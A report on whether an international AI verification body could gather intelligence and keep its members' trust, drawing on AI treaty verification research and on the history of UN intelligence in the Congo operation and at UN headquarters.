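# Could an International AI Verification Body Gather Intelligence and Keep Its Members' Trust?

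## What verification bodies do, what counts as intelligence, and what legitimacy means

A verification body is an international organisation that checks whether states keep an agreement. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Other bodies deal with chemical weapons and nuclear tests. No international AI verification body exists as of December 2026, but researchers have drafted agreements that would limit how states build and use the most powerful AI systems, and most of these depend on some way of checking compliance. Inspectors have long faced the problem that they will miss cheating if they learn only what states choose to tell them, but may seem like spies to the organisation's own members if they look for more.

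Suppose an AI agreement requires every member to report its large data centres, and one government tells the verification body's director that another member is running one it has not reported. The evidence is satellite photographs and a summary of an intercepted conversation, which the accusing government will not let anyone else see. The director must decide whether to investigate, whom to ask and what to reveal. Asking the accused state would alert it and give it time to move the chips. Asking other governments for corroboration would spread an accusation that may be false and make the body more dependent on the few states with large intelligence services.

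The director could buy her own satellite pictures, but they may not show whether a building is used for AI. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), visual imagery is unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other data centre, and may not even distinguish it from other industrial buildings, though the cooling equipment can help. Thermal imaging can show that a data centre is in use, because chips that run and need cooling around the clock keep the building's temperature within a narrow range. If she sends inspectors and they find a bank's ordinary servers, the accused state will want to know who prompted the inspection.

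Verification would be harder still if a state hid some of its AI chips and data centres. Researchers call undeclared chips and data centres "dark compute", where "compute" means the specialised hardware that trains and runs AI systems. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or imagery would reveal data centres on the seabed, one proposed hiding place.

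### How verification works

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them by making detection likely, and letting states that comply prove it to the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides AI verification into two tasks: checking that a state has accurately described its declared uses of compute, and checking that it has no undeclared uses.

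Declarations come first because they give inspectors something definite to test. A state can show that a facility exists and what goes on inside it, but it cannot easily show that no second facility exists. Harack and colleagues describe two ways of coping with this: searching for omissions alongside the routine checks, and counting an input that is hard to make. If a count shows that a country owns 100,000 AI chips and inspectors have accounted for 97,000, a secret project can draw on at most the other 3,000, plus any chips the count missed.

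Inspectors visit declared sites to compare them with the reports. Some treaties also let one party request a challenge inspection at a place in another state where it suspects a violation. They also provide for managed access, a set of rules that lets the host shield unrelated secrets while inspectors work. The body may also run its own remote sensors, such as cameras, seals or seismometers, with the knowledge and consent of the states where they are installed.

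States also have national technical means, which are their own methods of remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals collection. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to use these means to check each other's compliance and not to interfere with the other side's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with commentary, borrows that wording and notes similar language in Article XII of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in Article IV of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, and throughout New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. These clauses made satellite photography, which each side had treated as espionage, an agreed method of verification.

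But the protection lasts only as long as the treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The INF Treaty has also ended, and Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. New START's five-year extension, which CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* dates from early 2021, expired in February 2026. The satellites still operate, but the promises in those three treaties not to interfere with them have lapsed.

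Inspectors report their findings to a political organ made up of member states, such as the IAEA's Board of Governors or the UN Security Council. That organ, not the inspectors, judges whether the facts amount to a violation and what should follow. This spares the inspectors a political decision, but it also lets member states vote down a sound finding. Baker and colleagues note that if a state refuses to cooperate, the others can presume that it has something to hide, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is reasonable, but it can be badly wrong.

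### The tradeoff between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a state with nothing to hide might still keep inspectors out. They model two states. One can arm in secret. The other can respond with war or with arms of its own, or can offer a better bargain in return for restraint. In each period the second state has some probability τ of detecting a secret effort. In slightly simplified notation, a deal without inspections can hold only if

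δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon, and k is the cost of that effort. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than under the punishment for getting caught. S is how much the two sides together save under the deal, compared with that punishment, and δ, a number below one, discounts future payoffs. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most the other state can offer as a reward for honesty, multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered, either because monitors catch it or because the finished weapon appears.

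With the invented values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, G = 8 and S = 2, the deal needs a detection probability of about 22 per cent. If satellites and spies provide only 10 per cent, the deal fails unless the state under suspicion lets inspectors in.

Opening them raises τ, but it also shows the visitors other things, such as the layout of a base or the poor condition of its forces, that improve the visitors' prospects in a war. A workable deal therefore has to be transparent enough to expose cheating while leaving the inspected state secure enough that its rival does not exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no degree of openness achieves both, and the two sides get no deal, even though one would leave both better off.

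Coe and Vaynman test the idea on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which governments could count by espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each side could monitor alone, and agreements with inspections came in the rare situations where both sides thought the tradeoff was mild. Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq suggests that refusing inspections isn't always evidence of guilt. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections by UNSCOM, a UN commission, because it believed the United States would use the results to bring down the regime, and that the obstruction helped persuade others that Iraq still had banned weapons. In a later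 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can also make adversaries willing to sign agreements, sometimes with light monitoring and sometimes with very intrusive verification.

Satellites could count missile silos, but outside observers cannot reliably see what a rival's data centres compute, so Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral monitoring can contribute only a limited amount to verification. Inspectors or their instruments would have to go inside, where the tradeoff between verification and secrecy is sharpest. An army that regards its chips as part of its strength may be unwilling to disclose even where they are. Harack and colleagues place much of their hope in confidential computing, which runs an agreed computation on data and shows the parties the result but not the data. They expect workable tradeoffs for most of the agreements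 they study. Baker and colleagues also see promise in such techniques, but warn that many have yet to be built or seriously tested. An undeclared data centre would not have this equipment, so somebody would have to do the intelligence work of finding the site first.

### The intelligence cycle and four ways of gathering information

In this report, intelligence means information that people collect and analyse to answer a decision-maker's question. It may come from open or secret sources. Practitioners describe the work as a cycle. In the first step, direction, a decision-maker sets the question, such as whether the building at certain coordinates is an AI data centre and how large it is. Collection follows, then analysis, in which specialists compare the sources and judge how far to trust each one. In the last step, dissemination, the answer goes to the people who can use it, and their next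 question starts the cycle again.

A failure at any step wastes the work done at the others. Dorn (2010), in *United Nations Peacekeeping Intelligence*, gives an example from Rwanda, where an informant warned UN peacekeepers of the coming genocide and of a plan to kill some of the peacekeepers. The warning made no difference because headquarters in New York neither investigated it nor passed it on.

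Much of the argument about whether international bodies should "do intelligence" runs together four activities that carry quite different risks.

| Activity | In the data-centre case | Difficulty for the body |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing open sources | Staff study commercial satellite pictures, building permits and trade records | Politically safe, but a careful cheat leaves few public traces |
| Receiving intelligence from states | A government hands over photographs and a summary of an intercept | The giver chooses what to share, and the body may have no way to check it |
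| Collecting openly with its own staff and sensors | Inspectors visit, and the body's meters record power use | The host has to consent |
| Collecting clandestinely | The body secretly recruits an engineer or plants a hidden device | It breaks the host's law, and exposure could cost the body access everywhere |

*The Importance of Capitals in Peace Operations* (Chuter, 2014) uses "Intelligence", with a capital I, to mean getting information that another party wants to keep from you, without that party knowing you have it. This definition explains why people who agree that the UN needs better analysis can still recoil from the word. Chuter, who spent more than thirty years in British government defence work, adds that secret information is no more reliable than other information, and is often less so.

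The line between open and clandestine collection is blurred in practice. Dorn sorts the UN's possible methods into permitted, questionable and prohibited. Observation from a fixed post is permitted, a concealed observer is questionable, and entering a place without authorisation is prohibited. Unpaid informants are permitted, rewarded ones questionable and paid agents prohibited, yet Dorn also reports that some UN missions have paid informants. Chuter counts satellite imagery among the passive methods of secret intelligence, while Dorn lists it among the methods permitted to the UN. The difference is whether the observed states know about the observation and have accepted it, as the parties to the ABM Treaty did.

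### What legitimacy means and how to see it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes normative legitimacy, which is its subject, from sociological legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, that is, to make rules and set penalties for breaking them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. Members' trust in a verification body is a matter of sociological legitimacy, which the political scientists Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn define as the belief that an international organisation exercises its authority appropriately.

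Tallberg and Zürn look for the sources of that belief in both an organisation's procedures and its performance. For a verification body, the distinction is between accepting how inspectors reach a finding and accepting the finding itself. A government that welcomes a report against its enemy gives little evidence that it accepts the procedure, because it may simply like the result. Accepting an unwelcome finding because the inspectors followed the agreed rules is stronger evidence. Buchanan and Keohane call such a reason "content-independent". A club member who has agreed to be bound by the club's rules has the same kind of reason to follow a rule, whatever they think of it.

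Nobody can observe a government's beliefs directly, and praising an organisation is easy, so it is better to watch what members do when support requires some sacrifice. They may let inspectors in, including at short notice and at awkward places, or they may stall. They may lend good staff and pay their contributions, or leave posts empty. When a finding goes against them or an ally, they may act on it, dispute the evidence, or attack the people who produced it. When the mandate expires, they may renew it or let it lapse.

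These signs can mislead because self-interest and fear can produce the same behaviour as legitimacy, and Buchanan and Keohane distinguish legitimacy from both. A state may admit inspectors because it fears being bombed, or fund an organisation because it expects to control it. A single veto in the Security Council can also end a mandate that most members support. It therefore matters which members are withdrawing their support. The state under inspection, the states that supply money and intelligence, and the many that are neither suspects nor suppliers can judge the same body differently in the same year.

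### Two opposed claims

In 1960 Dag Hammarskjöld, then UN secretary-general, refused to back a permanent UN intelligence agency, saying, according to Dorn, that the organisation must have "clean hands". Mediators and inspectors can work inside a country because both sides believe they favour neither. Bribery, theft and eavesdropping destroy that belief once discovered, and suspicion then falls on colleagues who took no part. Chuter's objection is more practical. A secret service needs officers who can lie convincingly for years, a system of security clearances, and counter-espionage staff to keep hostile services out. An organisation whose employees come from the countries it watches would struggle to build any of this. Abilova and Novosseloff want the UN to have more intelligence, but in *Demystifying Intelligence in UN Peace Operations* (2016) they also hold that a multilateral organisation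 cannot carry out clandestine operations.

On the other hand, an international body without good intelligence can be caught by surprise. The UN gave its members no warning of the invasion of South Korea in 1950, the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, the Rwandan genocide in 1994 or the killings at Srebrenica in 1995, although, as Dorn points out, it had missions in or near all of these places. Dorn blames a lack of deep intelligence, but Rwanda only partly supports this explanation, because UN headquarters had a warning and did not pursue it. Such failures can destroy trust as well as lives. Buchanan and Keohane include "comparative benefit" among their criteria for legitimacy, and by that criterion an institution that cannot do the job states created it to do has a weaker claim to authority. An AI verification body that certified everyone's compliance while a member secretly trained a forbidden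 system would soon lose its reputation for impartiality.

Both claims are persuasive because they are mostly about different activities. The first is strongest against clandestine collection, which few supporters of the second demand. Hardly anyone on either side objects to open-source analysis. The serious dispute is over intelligence that states supply. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) argues that verification bodies and national agencies need each other. The bodies can carry out inspections because states see them as legitimate, while the agencies are better at detecting the first signs of secret cheating. He considers sharing intelligence risky for both but essential. The data-centre case shows the risk to the body, since the evidence came from one member with its own reasons for accusing another. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their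 methods for verifying AI agreements, but say its drawbacks include being adversarial and hard for third parties to check.

Scholars also disagree about how much an international institution should reveal. Buchanan and Keohane call for a "very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency". They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic inspect the car, so buyers assume the worst. But a government that expects its secrets to become public will not share them. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) find that states often want to expose another state's violations but hold back for fear of revealing their sources and methods. They propose an international organisation that can keep this material secret, analyse it and act on it. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations can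 weaken a regime by showing how common cheating is and by making the threat to other states more vivid.

The director in the example can keep the intercept secret and still respect sceptical members' doubts only if she uses it just to choose where to send inspectors and bases the finding on what they see there. If the host refuses to let them in, she has to either break her promise of secrecy to the government that gave her the intercept or ask the other members to take her word for it.

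## The Congo operation, 1960 to 1964: the UN's first intelligence branch

The UN set up its first intelligence branch in 1961, the year after Hammarskjöld refused to back a permanent intelligence agency. The branch belonged to the peacekeeping force in the Congo. The country became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960, and within a week its soldiers mutinied. Belgium had kept Africans out of the officer corps. Belgium sent troops to protect European residents. On 11 July the mineral-rich province of Katanga declared its own independence under Moïse Tshombe, with Belgian military aid and the support of Belgian mining companies. The Congolese government asked the UN for help, and on 14 July the Security Council approved a force, known by its French initials as ONUC, that grew to almost 20,000 people.

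### "Clean hands" and a "serious handicap"

In *Intelligence and Peacekeeping*, Dorn and Bell (1995) piece together the branch's history from its files in the UN archives. They report that Hammarskjöld told his Congo advisory committee at an early meeting that the force could not risk using the secretive practices of intelligence services. He admitted in the same discussion that having no intelligence network was a serious handicap.

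A force caught spying could lose its host's consent, and the Cold War made exposure riskier. The Soviet Union supported the Congolese prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, and fell out with Hammarskjöld over the operation. *United Nations Peacekeeping in the Congo* (Lefever and Joshua, 1966) recounts that the Soviet Union later demanded a UN secretariat subject to a Communist veto. A spying scandal would have helped the Soviet case. Hammarskjöld's civilian officials also argued that a force sent to keep the peace and train Congolese soldiers did not need an intelligence system.

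ONUC's officers disagreed. Its first commander, the Swedish general Carl von Horn, suggested that the UN had banned the word "intelligence", and at the end of 1960 he asked for "an information gathering and processing agency" instead. Earlier, on 8 November, Baluba tribesmen had ambushed an Irish patrol near Niemba, and only two of its members survived. The patrol had thought the Baluba were friendly, and the Baluba could not tell UN soldiers from troops hostile to them. Dorn and Bell think a proper intelligence organisation might have prevented the deaths. That is uncertain, because by one account a Swedish officer had warned the patrol's leader to be careful and the patrol did not take the warning seriously.

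### What changed in February 1961

The Congo had meanwhile split into four camps. President Joseph Kasavubu had dismissed Lumumba, who refused to step down, and Lumumba's deputy ran a rival government in Stanleyville. South Kasai had followed Katanga in declaring independence. The crisis peaked when news of Lumumba's death broke in February 1961. On 21 February the Security Council adopted Resolution 161, which authorised "all appropriate measures" to prevent civil war, including force as a last resort.

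The civilian leadership accepted an intelligence branch only after the new mandate. The deaths at Niemba and von Horn's request had not persuaded them, which suggests that the mandate mattered more than the danger. Commanders who may have to fight need to know where the other side's troops are and how well they are armed.

They could not get this from friendly governments. According to Indar Jit Rikhye, an Indian general and the secretary-general's military adviser, none of the countries with embassies and intelligence officers in the Congo would share what they knew, although many had voted for the operation. *The Cloak and the Blue Beret* (Dorn 1999) gives an extreme example of a state's secret service acting against its diplomacy. The United States supported ONUC in the Security Council, yet Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) headquarters instructed its station chief in Leopoldville, the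 Congolese capital, to assassinate Lumumba, whom the UN was responsible for guarding.

### The Military Information Branch

Officials named the new body the Military Information Branch and sent memos asking colleagues to use only that name, but its first two chiefs, Bjørn Egge and N. Borchgrevink, called themselves Chief of Military Intelligence. The branch had to warn of threats to UN personnel and of fighting between factions, prepare commanders for particular operations, and estimate how many weapons and mercenaries were entering the country. This last task was the closest to arms inspection, because Katanga had reason to hide both.

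The UN's intelligence work in the Congo began badly. In April 1961 the Congolese interior minister visited Port Francqui under UN escort and told the local soldiers that the UN would disarm them if their attitude did not change. Nobody in the escort reported the speech to an intelligence officer. The next evening the soldiers attacked the town's Ghanaian garrison, and UN records list 47 dead. In September ONUC misjudged the strength of Katanga's army when it tried to round up the province's mercenaries, and a single Katangese jet almost paralysed the UN force. Rikhye wrote in November that an efficient intelligence service was "totally lacking".

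Borchgrevink was just as blunt about his own branch in a report of 7 March 1962. Its headquarters had nine officers: himself, an executive officer, five desk officers and two interrogators. Some had no intelligence training, and not all could speak both French and English. An earlier report had put the intelligence staff in Katanga, the most important province, at "one-half man". The force commander sent intelligence to New York that the branch had never evaluated, and the operations staff deployed troops without consulting the branch.

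A few days later Rikhye approved a larger branch with sections for radio monitoring and photo interpretation, a counter-intelligence officer, and a liaison officer for each of the six provinces. Only the branch could now prepare intelligence reports for New York. By 17 September 1962 it had 27 intelligence officers in the provinces and with national brigades. Lefever and Joshua write that the information branch had more staff than any other at the Leopoldville headquarters. But three of the six provincial commands had no liaison officer in July 1962, and officers often went home soon after learning the work.

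### What each method produced

Radio interception began without an order from headquarters. In late 1961 a visiting intelligence officer found that the commander of an Ethiopian battalion at Kabalo, in northern Katanga, had set up his own listening service with a commercial receiver. A local man took down the messages in Swahili and translated them into French. Rikhye approved a formal monitoring service in February 1962. Between 30 March and 30 April, the UN's Katanga headquarters intercepted 382 messages, many of them sensitive but sent without any code. By May it was listening 24 hours a day.

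Ulric Lindencrona, whose job was to break Katanga's codes, solved a substitution cipher called "Charlie" in early September 1962. He could not solve "Cessar", which all Katangese units used and which he thought the most important. The uncoded and broken messages were still valuable. In late December 1962 ONUC intercepted an order to bomb the Elisabethville airfield on the night of the 29th, and this set off the UN's final advance into Katanga. On 10 January 1963 it learned that 1,200 Katangese gendarmes had reached Luena and were waiting for heavy guns. The service may have been less orderly than its plans suggest, since the Ethiopian general Kebbede Guebre, then the force commander, called the interception in this campaign "improvised".

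For most of the operation the UN had little aerial photography. Two Indian bombers carried cameras designed to record bomb damage, and crews on transport planes took pictures through the windows with hand-held cameras. In December 1961, UN jets sent to attack the airfield at Shinkolobwe hit the hospital. The chief of fighter operations, S. Lampell, wrote that photographs of the target would most likely have prevented the mistake.

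In November 1962 Sweden sent two reconnaissance aircraft and a team of photo interpreters. They found that many of the Katangese planes on the UN's lists could not fly, and that supposed underground shelters and anti-aircraft batteries at some airfields did not exist. Guebre reported that before the last campaign the UN knew where Katanga's fighters were, two Vampires and eight to ten Harvards. According to Lefever and Joshua, the UN located all of Katanga's aircraft, mainly from the air, and destroyed them on the ground as the campaign began.

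The branch also questioned detained mercenaries and people who fled from the Katangese side. It carried out 300 interrogations between July 1960 and March 1962, some of which took days. One of the most useful sources was Cleophas Kanyinda, a clerk who paid the mercenaries' salaries. He took refuge in a UN camp on 25 November 1962 and gave the names and whereabouts of several dozen mercenaries. Two vehicle mechanics named 52 mercenaries and described weapons dumps near Jadotville. ONUC's command told its troops to follow the Geneva Convention on prisoners. Dorn and Bell found no sign that interrogators mistreated anyone, but the evidence comes largely from the UN's own files, where abuse might not appear.

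Informants were a larger part of the work than outsiders realised. The files show paid and unpaid sources, including a mercenary, people in Katangese government circles and several contacts in the Elisabethville post office. A tip from an inside source led to a warehouse search on 6 April 1962 that turned up 40 to 50 aircraft engines. Conor Cruise O'Brien, who had represented the UN in Katanga, wrote in a 1962 memoir that the network consisted only of a Greek former policeman with poor French and a few houseboys.

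But informants could mislead. Two heard separately that Katanga had assembled 20 to 30 Fouga jets at Kolwezi by late 1962. Swedish aerial photographs suggested a much weaker air force, and the final campaign confirmed this. Katangese officials had an interest in exaggerating their strength, so both informants could have repeated the same falsehood in good faith. Without the photographs, the branch would have had no good way to check their reports.

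### Objections inside the operation

By 1962 the branch was listening to military radio and paying informants, which was hard to reconcile with "clean hands", and its post-office contacts had helped it intercept a letter to a Katangese minister. Rikhye argued that the radio monitoring was "invisible" and therefore did not violate ONUC's agreements with Congolese factions, including a ceasefire with Katanga. Dorn calls this "somewhat questionable", which is too mild, because the factions' inability to detect the monitoring meant only that they would not complain, not that the agreements permitted it.

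Using agents met firmer resistance. Borchgrevink said that the UN had used them "on a very limited scale" and that they also worked in neighbouring states, through which arms and mercenaries reached Katanga. In early 1962 the force commander asked for a "special mission" to gather intelligence in the surrounding countries, and the branch nominated a French-speaking Canadian officer. The commander of the Canadian contingent refused to release him. He said that Canadians could not serve outside the Congo without their government's approval, and that the government was unlikely to approve a covert task. The branch found nobody else suitable and dropped the mission. Guebre also thought it "not advisable" for the UN to employ professional agents.

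### Why the branch was tolerated

Contributing states may have accepted the branch's work because the operation was dangerous. Dorn and Bell count 234 deaths in the operation, and few governments would want their soldiers to go on patrol knowing as little as the Irish had at Niemba. Danger can explain why these states accepted warnings of attack, but it is a weaker explanation for why they accepted the branch's other work, such as finding out how Katanga had imported its vehicles.

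The mandate and the setting probably helped more. The Security Council had told the force to prevent civil war and remove foreign mercenaries, and the main target was a breakaway province with no seat at the UN. The work became harder to defend when it crossed a border, as the Canadian refusal shows. Even so, informants looked for Katangese jets across the river in Congo (Brazzaville), and the branch ordered "discreet inquiries" into whether the Rhodesian government had helped Katanga import 600 Land Rovers. The UN's monitoring service also had authority to intercept the radio traffic of the Congolese National Army, the army of the state that had invited the UN in.

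The branch received little publicity, but it was not a complete secret. According to a 1981 book cited by Dorn and Bell, neither New York nor Leopoldville had any staff dealing with intelligence. But Lefever and Joshua had described the branch, including its radio interception, fifteen years earlier in a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They also found that most national contingents communicated directly and often with their governments, and that seven had their own radio links home by January 1962. Many of the states that supplied troops could therefore have learned of the branch through their contingents.

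Governments' silence about the branch is weak evidence that they thought it legitimate, because they were busy with a much larger quarrel over what ONUC was for. Several withdrew their contingents in early 1961 in protest at Hammarskjöld's policy, and France and the Soviet Union often attacked how he and his successor, U Thant, interpreted the mandate. States' responses when the branch needed something from them are better evidence. Sweden supplied aircraft for photography and photo interpreters, the Canadian commander would not lend an officer for covert work, and the governments with the best intelligence did not share it.

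### Closure, and a lesson left in the files

The branch lost its main purpose when Tshombe capitulated in January 1963. UN headquarters ordered ONUC to cut its staff by 30 per cent, and in March Guebre merged the information and operations branches, reducing the number of officers, secretaries and non-commissioned officers in the Leopoldville headquarters from 36 to 26. The same round of cuts ended the radio monitoring service, and the provincial liaison posts closed in August. The last UN troops left on 30 June 1964.

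The UN did not keep the branch as a model, partly because the Congo operation had been so expensive. Lefever and Joshua put the cost of the military operation at $411 million, and Dorn writes that it almost bankrupted the UN. The UN sent no further peacekeeping mission to Africa for a quarter of a century. Most missions in that period monitored ceasefires that both sides had accepted, and seemed to need little intelligence. Cold War suspicion of the secretary-general's powers also ruled out a permanent intelligence body, and later caused problems for the intelligence offices that his successors tried to set up in New York from 1987.

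The branch was an awkward model for a civilian organisation because it had developed to serve a force at war, and some of its best work was identifying targets for pilots to bomb. *Assembling intelligence in United Nations peacekeeping* (De Franco and Moe, 2024) compares the Congo with later missions in Haiti and Mali. It argues that military priorities and the legacy of counter-insurgency shaped intelligence in all three, often at odds with broader aims such as protecting civilians.

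The euphemism made the branch easier to start but made its lessons harder to pass on. Officials who would not call the work intelligence could hardly write a manual for it, train people in it or ask member states what its limits should be. Lefever and Joshua list too few specialists and too little money to buy information among the branch's main problems. In Somalia in the 1990s, a UN mission again paid informants and agents, and its chief administrative officer kept a record of their names and payments in his safe. In 1999, Dorn found that the UN still had no guidelines on how its missions could gather information or what they should keep secret, and that commanders, contingents or even individuals often decided for themselves. The UN adopted a policy excluding clandestine methods only in 2017.

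## UN headquarters, 1987 to 2010: intelligence offices that were closed, rejected or renamed

For more than twenty years after the Congo operation, UN headquarters in New York had no intelligence staff of its own. In 1962 Britain had proposed giving the secretariat a small military staff, including intelligence officers, to study places where the UN might have to send troops, but the proposal was not adopted. Dorn (2005), in *Intelligence at UN Headquarters?*, quotes a standard peacekeepers' handbook of the 1970s and 1980s that called intelligence "a dirty word". Still, between 1987 and 2008 UN officials tried four times to set up a headquarters office that could analyse conflicts and warn of new ones. Two opened and later closed. Member states rejected the other two, though one came back under a milder name.

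### The Office for Research and the Collection of Information, 1987 to 1992

Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the secretary-general to bring a threat to peace before the Security Council. Secretaries-general have intervened in more than one hundred conflicts, but Dorn counts only one intervention, in the Congo in 1960, that began with a formal use of this power. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, secretary-general from 1982 to 1991, blamed this on a lack of information. In 1987 he created the Office for Research and the Collection of Information (ORCI) to follow global trends, write profiles of countries and conflicts, track refugee movements and warn him of emerging crises.

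The United States, Britain and France supported ORCI partly because it would replace the Political Information News Service, a UN unit that a Soviet national managed. ORCI's head, James Jonah of Sierra Leone, was a long-serving international civil servant. But a group of American senators, including Bob Dole and William Roth, wrote to Pérez de Cuéllar that the new office could "provide a cover" for Soviet spies in the United States, and sponsored a bill to withhold US money from it. They also objected that it would study the internal politics of member states. The State Department answered that the office was not a spy base and would save money by merging several UN sections. According to Dorn, the senators then backed down, although other accounts say that the United States did block funds. Other governments disliked the office because they feared UN interference in their affairs.

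ORCI was too weak to justify these fears. It began during a recruitment freeze with 20 staff, fewer than half of them professionals. It received the news on primitive teletype machines. Other UN departments were reluctant to share information with it, and senior officials kept asking its analysts to write speeches. Dorn found that ORCI issued no significant early warnings. One of its officers said it had helped to warn of ethnic strife in Burundi, but colleagues told Dorn that others had done that work. The next secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, disbanded ORCI in 1992. Political hostility made it harder for ORCI to get resources, but the hiring freeze and the speechwriting would have hurt it anyway.

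### Officers on loan: the Information and Research Unit, 1993 to 1999

When ORCI opened, the UN had fewer than half a dozen peacekeeping missions, all small. By late 1993 it had more than 70,000 peacekeepers in over a dozen missions. Lewis MacKenzie, a Canadian general who had commanded UN troops in Sarajevo, complained that headquarters staff were "at cocktail parties" while his soldiers were in danger. In April 1993 the new Department of Peacekeeping Operations opened what became the Situation Centre, where duty officers worked around the clock, taking calls and daily reports from every mission.

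The missions could report only what their own people saw. Governments with embassies and intelligence services knew far more, but the major powers would not send sensitive material to New York unless they had someone inside the secretariat to control who read it. The Situation Centre therefore added an Information and Research Unit in September 1993. An American officer arrived in October, French and British officers about two months later, and a Russian in March 1995. China, the other permanent member of the Security Council, declined to take part.

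Most of the four came from their countries' intelligence agencies, and their governments went on paying them. They did not regard the head of the Situation Centre as their superior, and the unit did not appear on the official staff charts. To get American information, they typed a request into a US terminal on the 32nd floor of the UN building. An officer at the US mission across the street coordinated the reply, after American agencies had removed whatever they did not want the UN to see. In return, the four governments wanted the UN's coded reports from the field, and some of these may have reached national capitals.

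The unit relied on its officers to watch each other for bias. Everyone working on a crisis normally had to agree on a report before it went to a handful of senior officials. Kofi Annan, then head of peacekeeping, valued the reports but warned that "the big powers only give us what they want us to know".

### What the unit reported from eastern Zaire

Dorn obtained the unit's uncensored reports on eastern Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and interviewed some of the people involved. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, more than a million Hutu refugees lived in camps there. Soldiers and militiamen who had taken part in the killing lived among them and raided Rwanda, whose new Tutsi-led government wanted the camps gone. The United States had close links with that government, and France with the Hutu side. On 15 November 1996 the Security Council approved a Canadian-led force to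 bring aid to the refugees and help them return.

The unit's reports on arms smuggling contained details that UN staff could hardly have found for themselves. The Council had banned arms sales to the defeated Rwandan army, and Zaire's government said it was complying. The reports traced two main supply routes, one from Belgium through Bulgaria, Egypt or Sudan and the other from South Africa, and alleged that sons of President Mobutu flew in weapons themselves. They also reported that somebody had paid $15,000 to the military in the border town of Goma to cover up one delivery. Militias were eating World Food Programme supplies, and smugglers were moving weapons in UN agencies' vehicles.

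The unit's forecasts were uneven. On 26 August it wrote that nobody could rule out "a quick operation" by Rwanda, with Uganda's support, against the fighters in the camps. The main attack came in mid-November, just after the Council approved the force. But the unit also warned twice of an imminent coup against Mobutu that did not happen. In December it predicted that the Zairian rebels fighting alongside Rwanda would not keep winning, but they took the capital the following May.

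The attack sent more than 600,000 refugees back to Rwanda, and the case for the Canadian-led force came to depend on how many remained. The United States, which now wanted to cancel the mission, put the number as low as 20,000 and said that its aerial and satellite pictures proved it. The unit's French and British officers thought this was far too low. They had figures from French reconnaissance flights and UN agencies on the ground, and one officer noticed that the supposedly recent American pictures showed clear skies in the rainy season. The unit's estimate was 400,000. The force's commander, Maurice Baril, flew over the area himself and later settled on about 220,000. If he was right, the American figure was about a tenth of the true number and the unit's was nearly double it. The mission was abandoned after the United States withdrew its support.

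A French slant may explain part of the error. The French officer led the work on Zaire, the reports relied heavily on French intelligence, and several of them matched the French government's view. According to one report, the United States had "strongly supported and established the rebellion". Dorn thinks it more likely that the US government first wanted the mission to succeed and changed its mind as its allies began to win. It is hard to imagine an American officer approving the report's claim, so the rule that everyone had to agree was probably not strictly enforced. Having several suppliers helped the UN by revealing a dispute it would have missed with American figures alone. But it couldn't settle the dispute, and Dorn concludes that the UN needed a way to collect information itself.

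### The end of lent staff

The UN called officers on loan "gratis personnel" because their governments paid their salaries. In October 1996 it had 442 of the kind that later became controversial, including 112 who worked for UNSCOM, the commission that inspected Iraq's weapons. In a March 1997 debate in the General Assembly's budget committee, Pakistan's delegate pointed out that 125 of the peacekeeping department's 143 military staff were on loan, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997). Tanzania, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing states, called the system "skewed against them", since only governments with money to spare could keep an officer in New York. Developing states had sent thousands of soldiers on UN missions but held only 32 of the 125 loaned posts in the peacekeeping department.

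They were worried about access to information as well as jobs. Cuba's delegate said that some states used loans of staff to "infiltrate the Secretariat" and obtain sensitive information. Pakistan and Cuba both cited the secretary-general's finding that some governments, when he asked them to nominate candidates for regular UN posts, had said they would rather lend people. The American delegate replied that only serving officers had the necessary expertise, and that missions could not wait for the UN's slow recruitment. But he also said that one benefit of lending staff was that they took what they had learned about the UN back to their governments, which was close to what Cuba feared.

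Wealthier states also had doubts about officers lent by governments. According to the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 51st Meeting* (1997), Japan's delegate worried that people who were not UN staff were sometimes making decisions. The president of the UN staff committee said that lent officers would naturally be loyal to whoever paid them. Turkey's delegate found this insulting and saw no reason to suspect a few officers in New York when more than a million soldiers had served in peacekeeping while on their governments' payrolls. Unlike soldiers on patrol, however, officers at headquarters could influence what the secretary-general read. James Jonah, the former head of ORCI, who now represented Sierra Leone, observed that the states most in favour of lending officers were the ones that kept demanding cuts in the UN's own staff.

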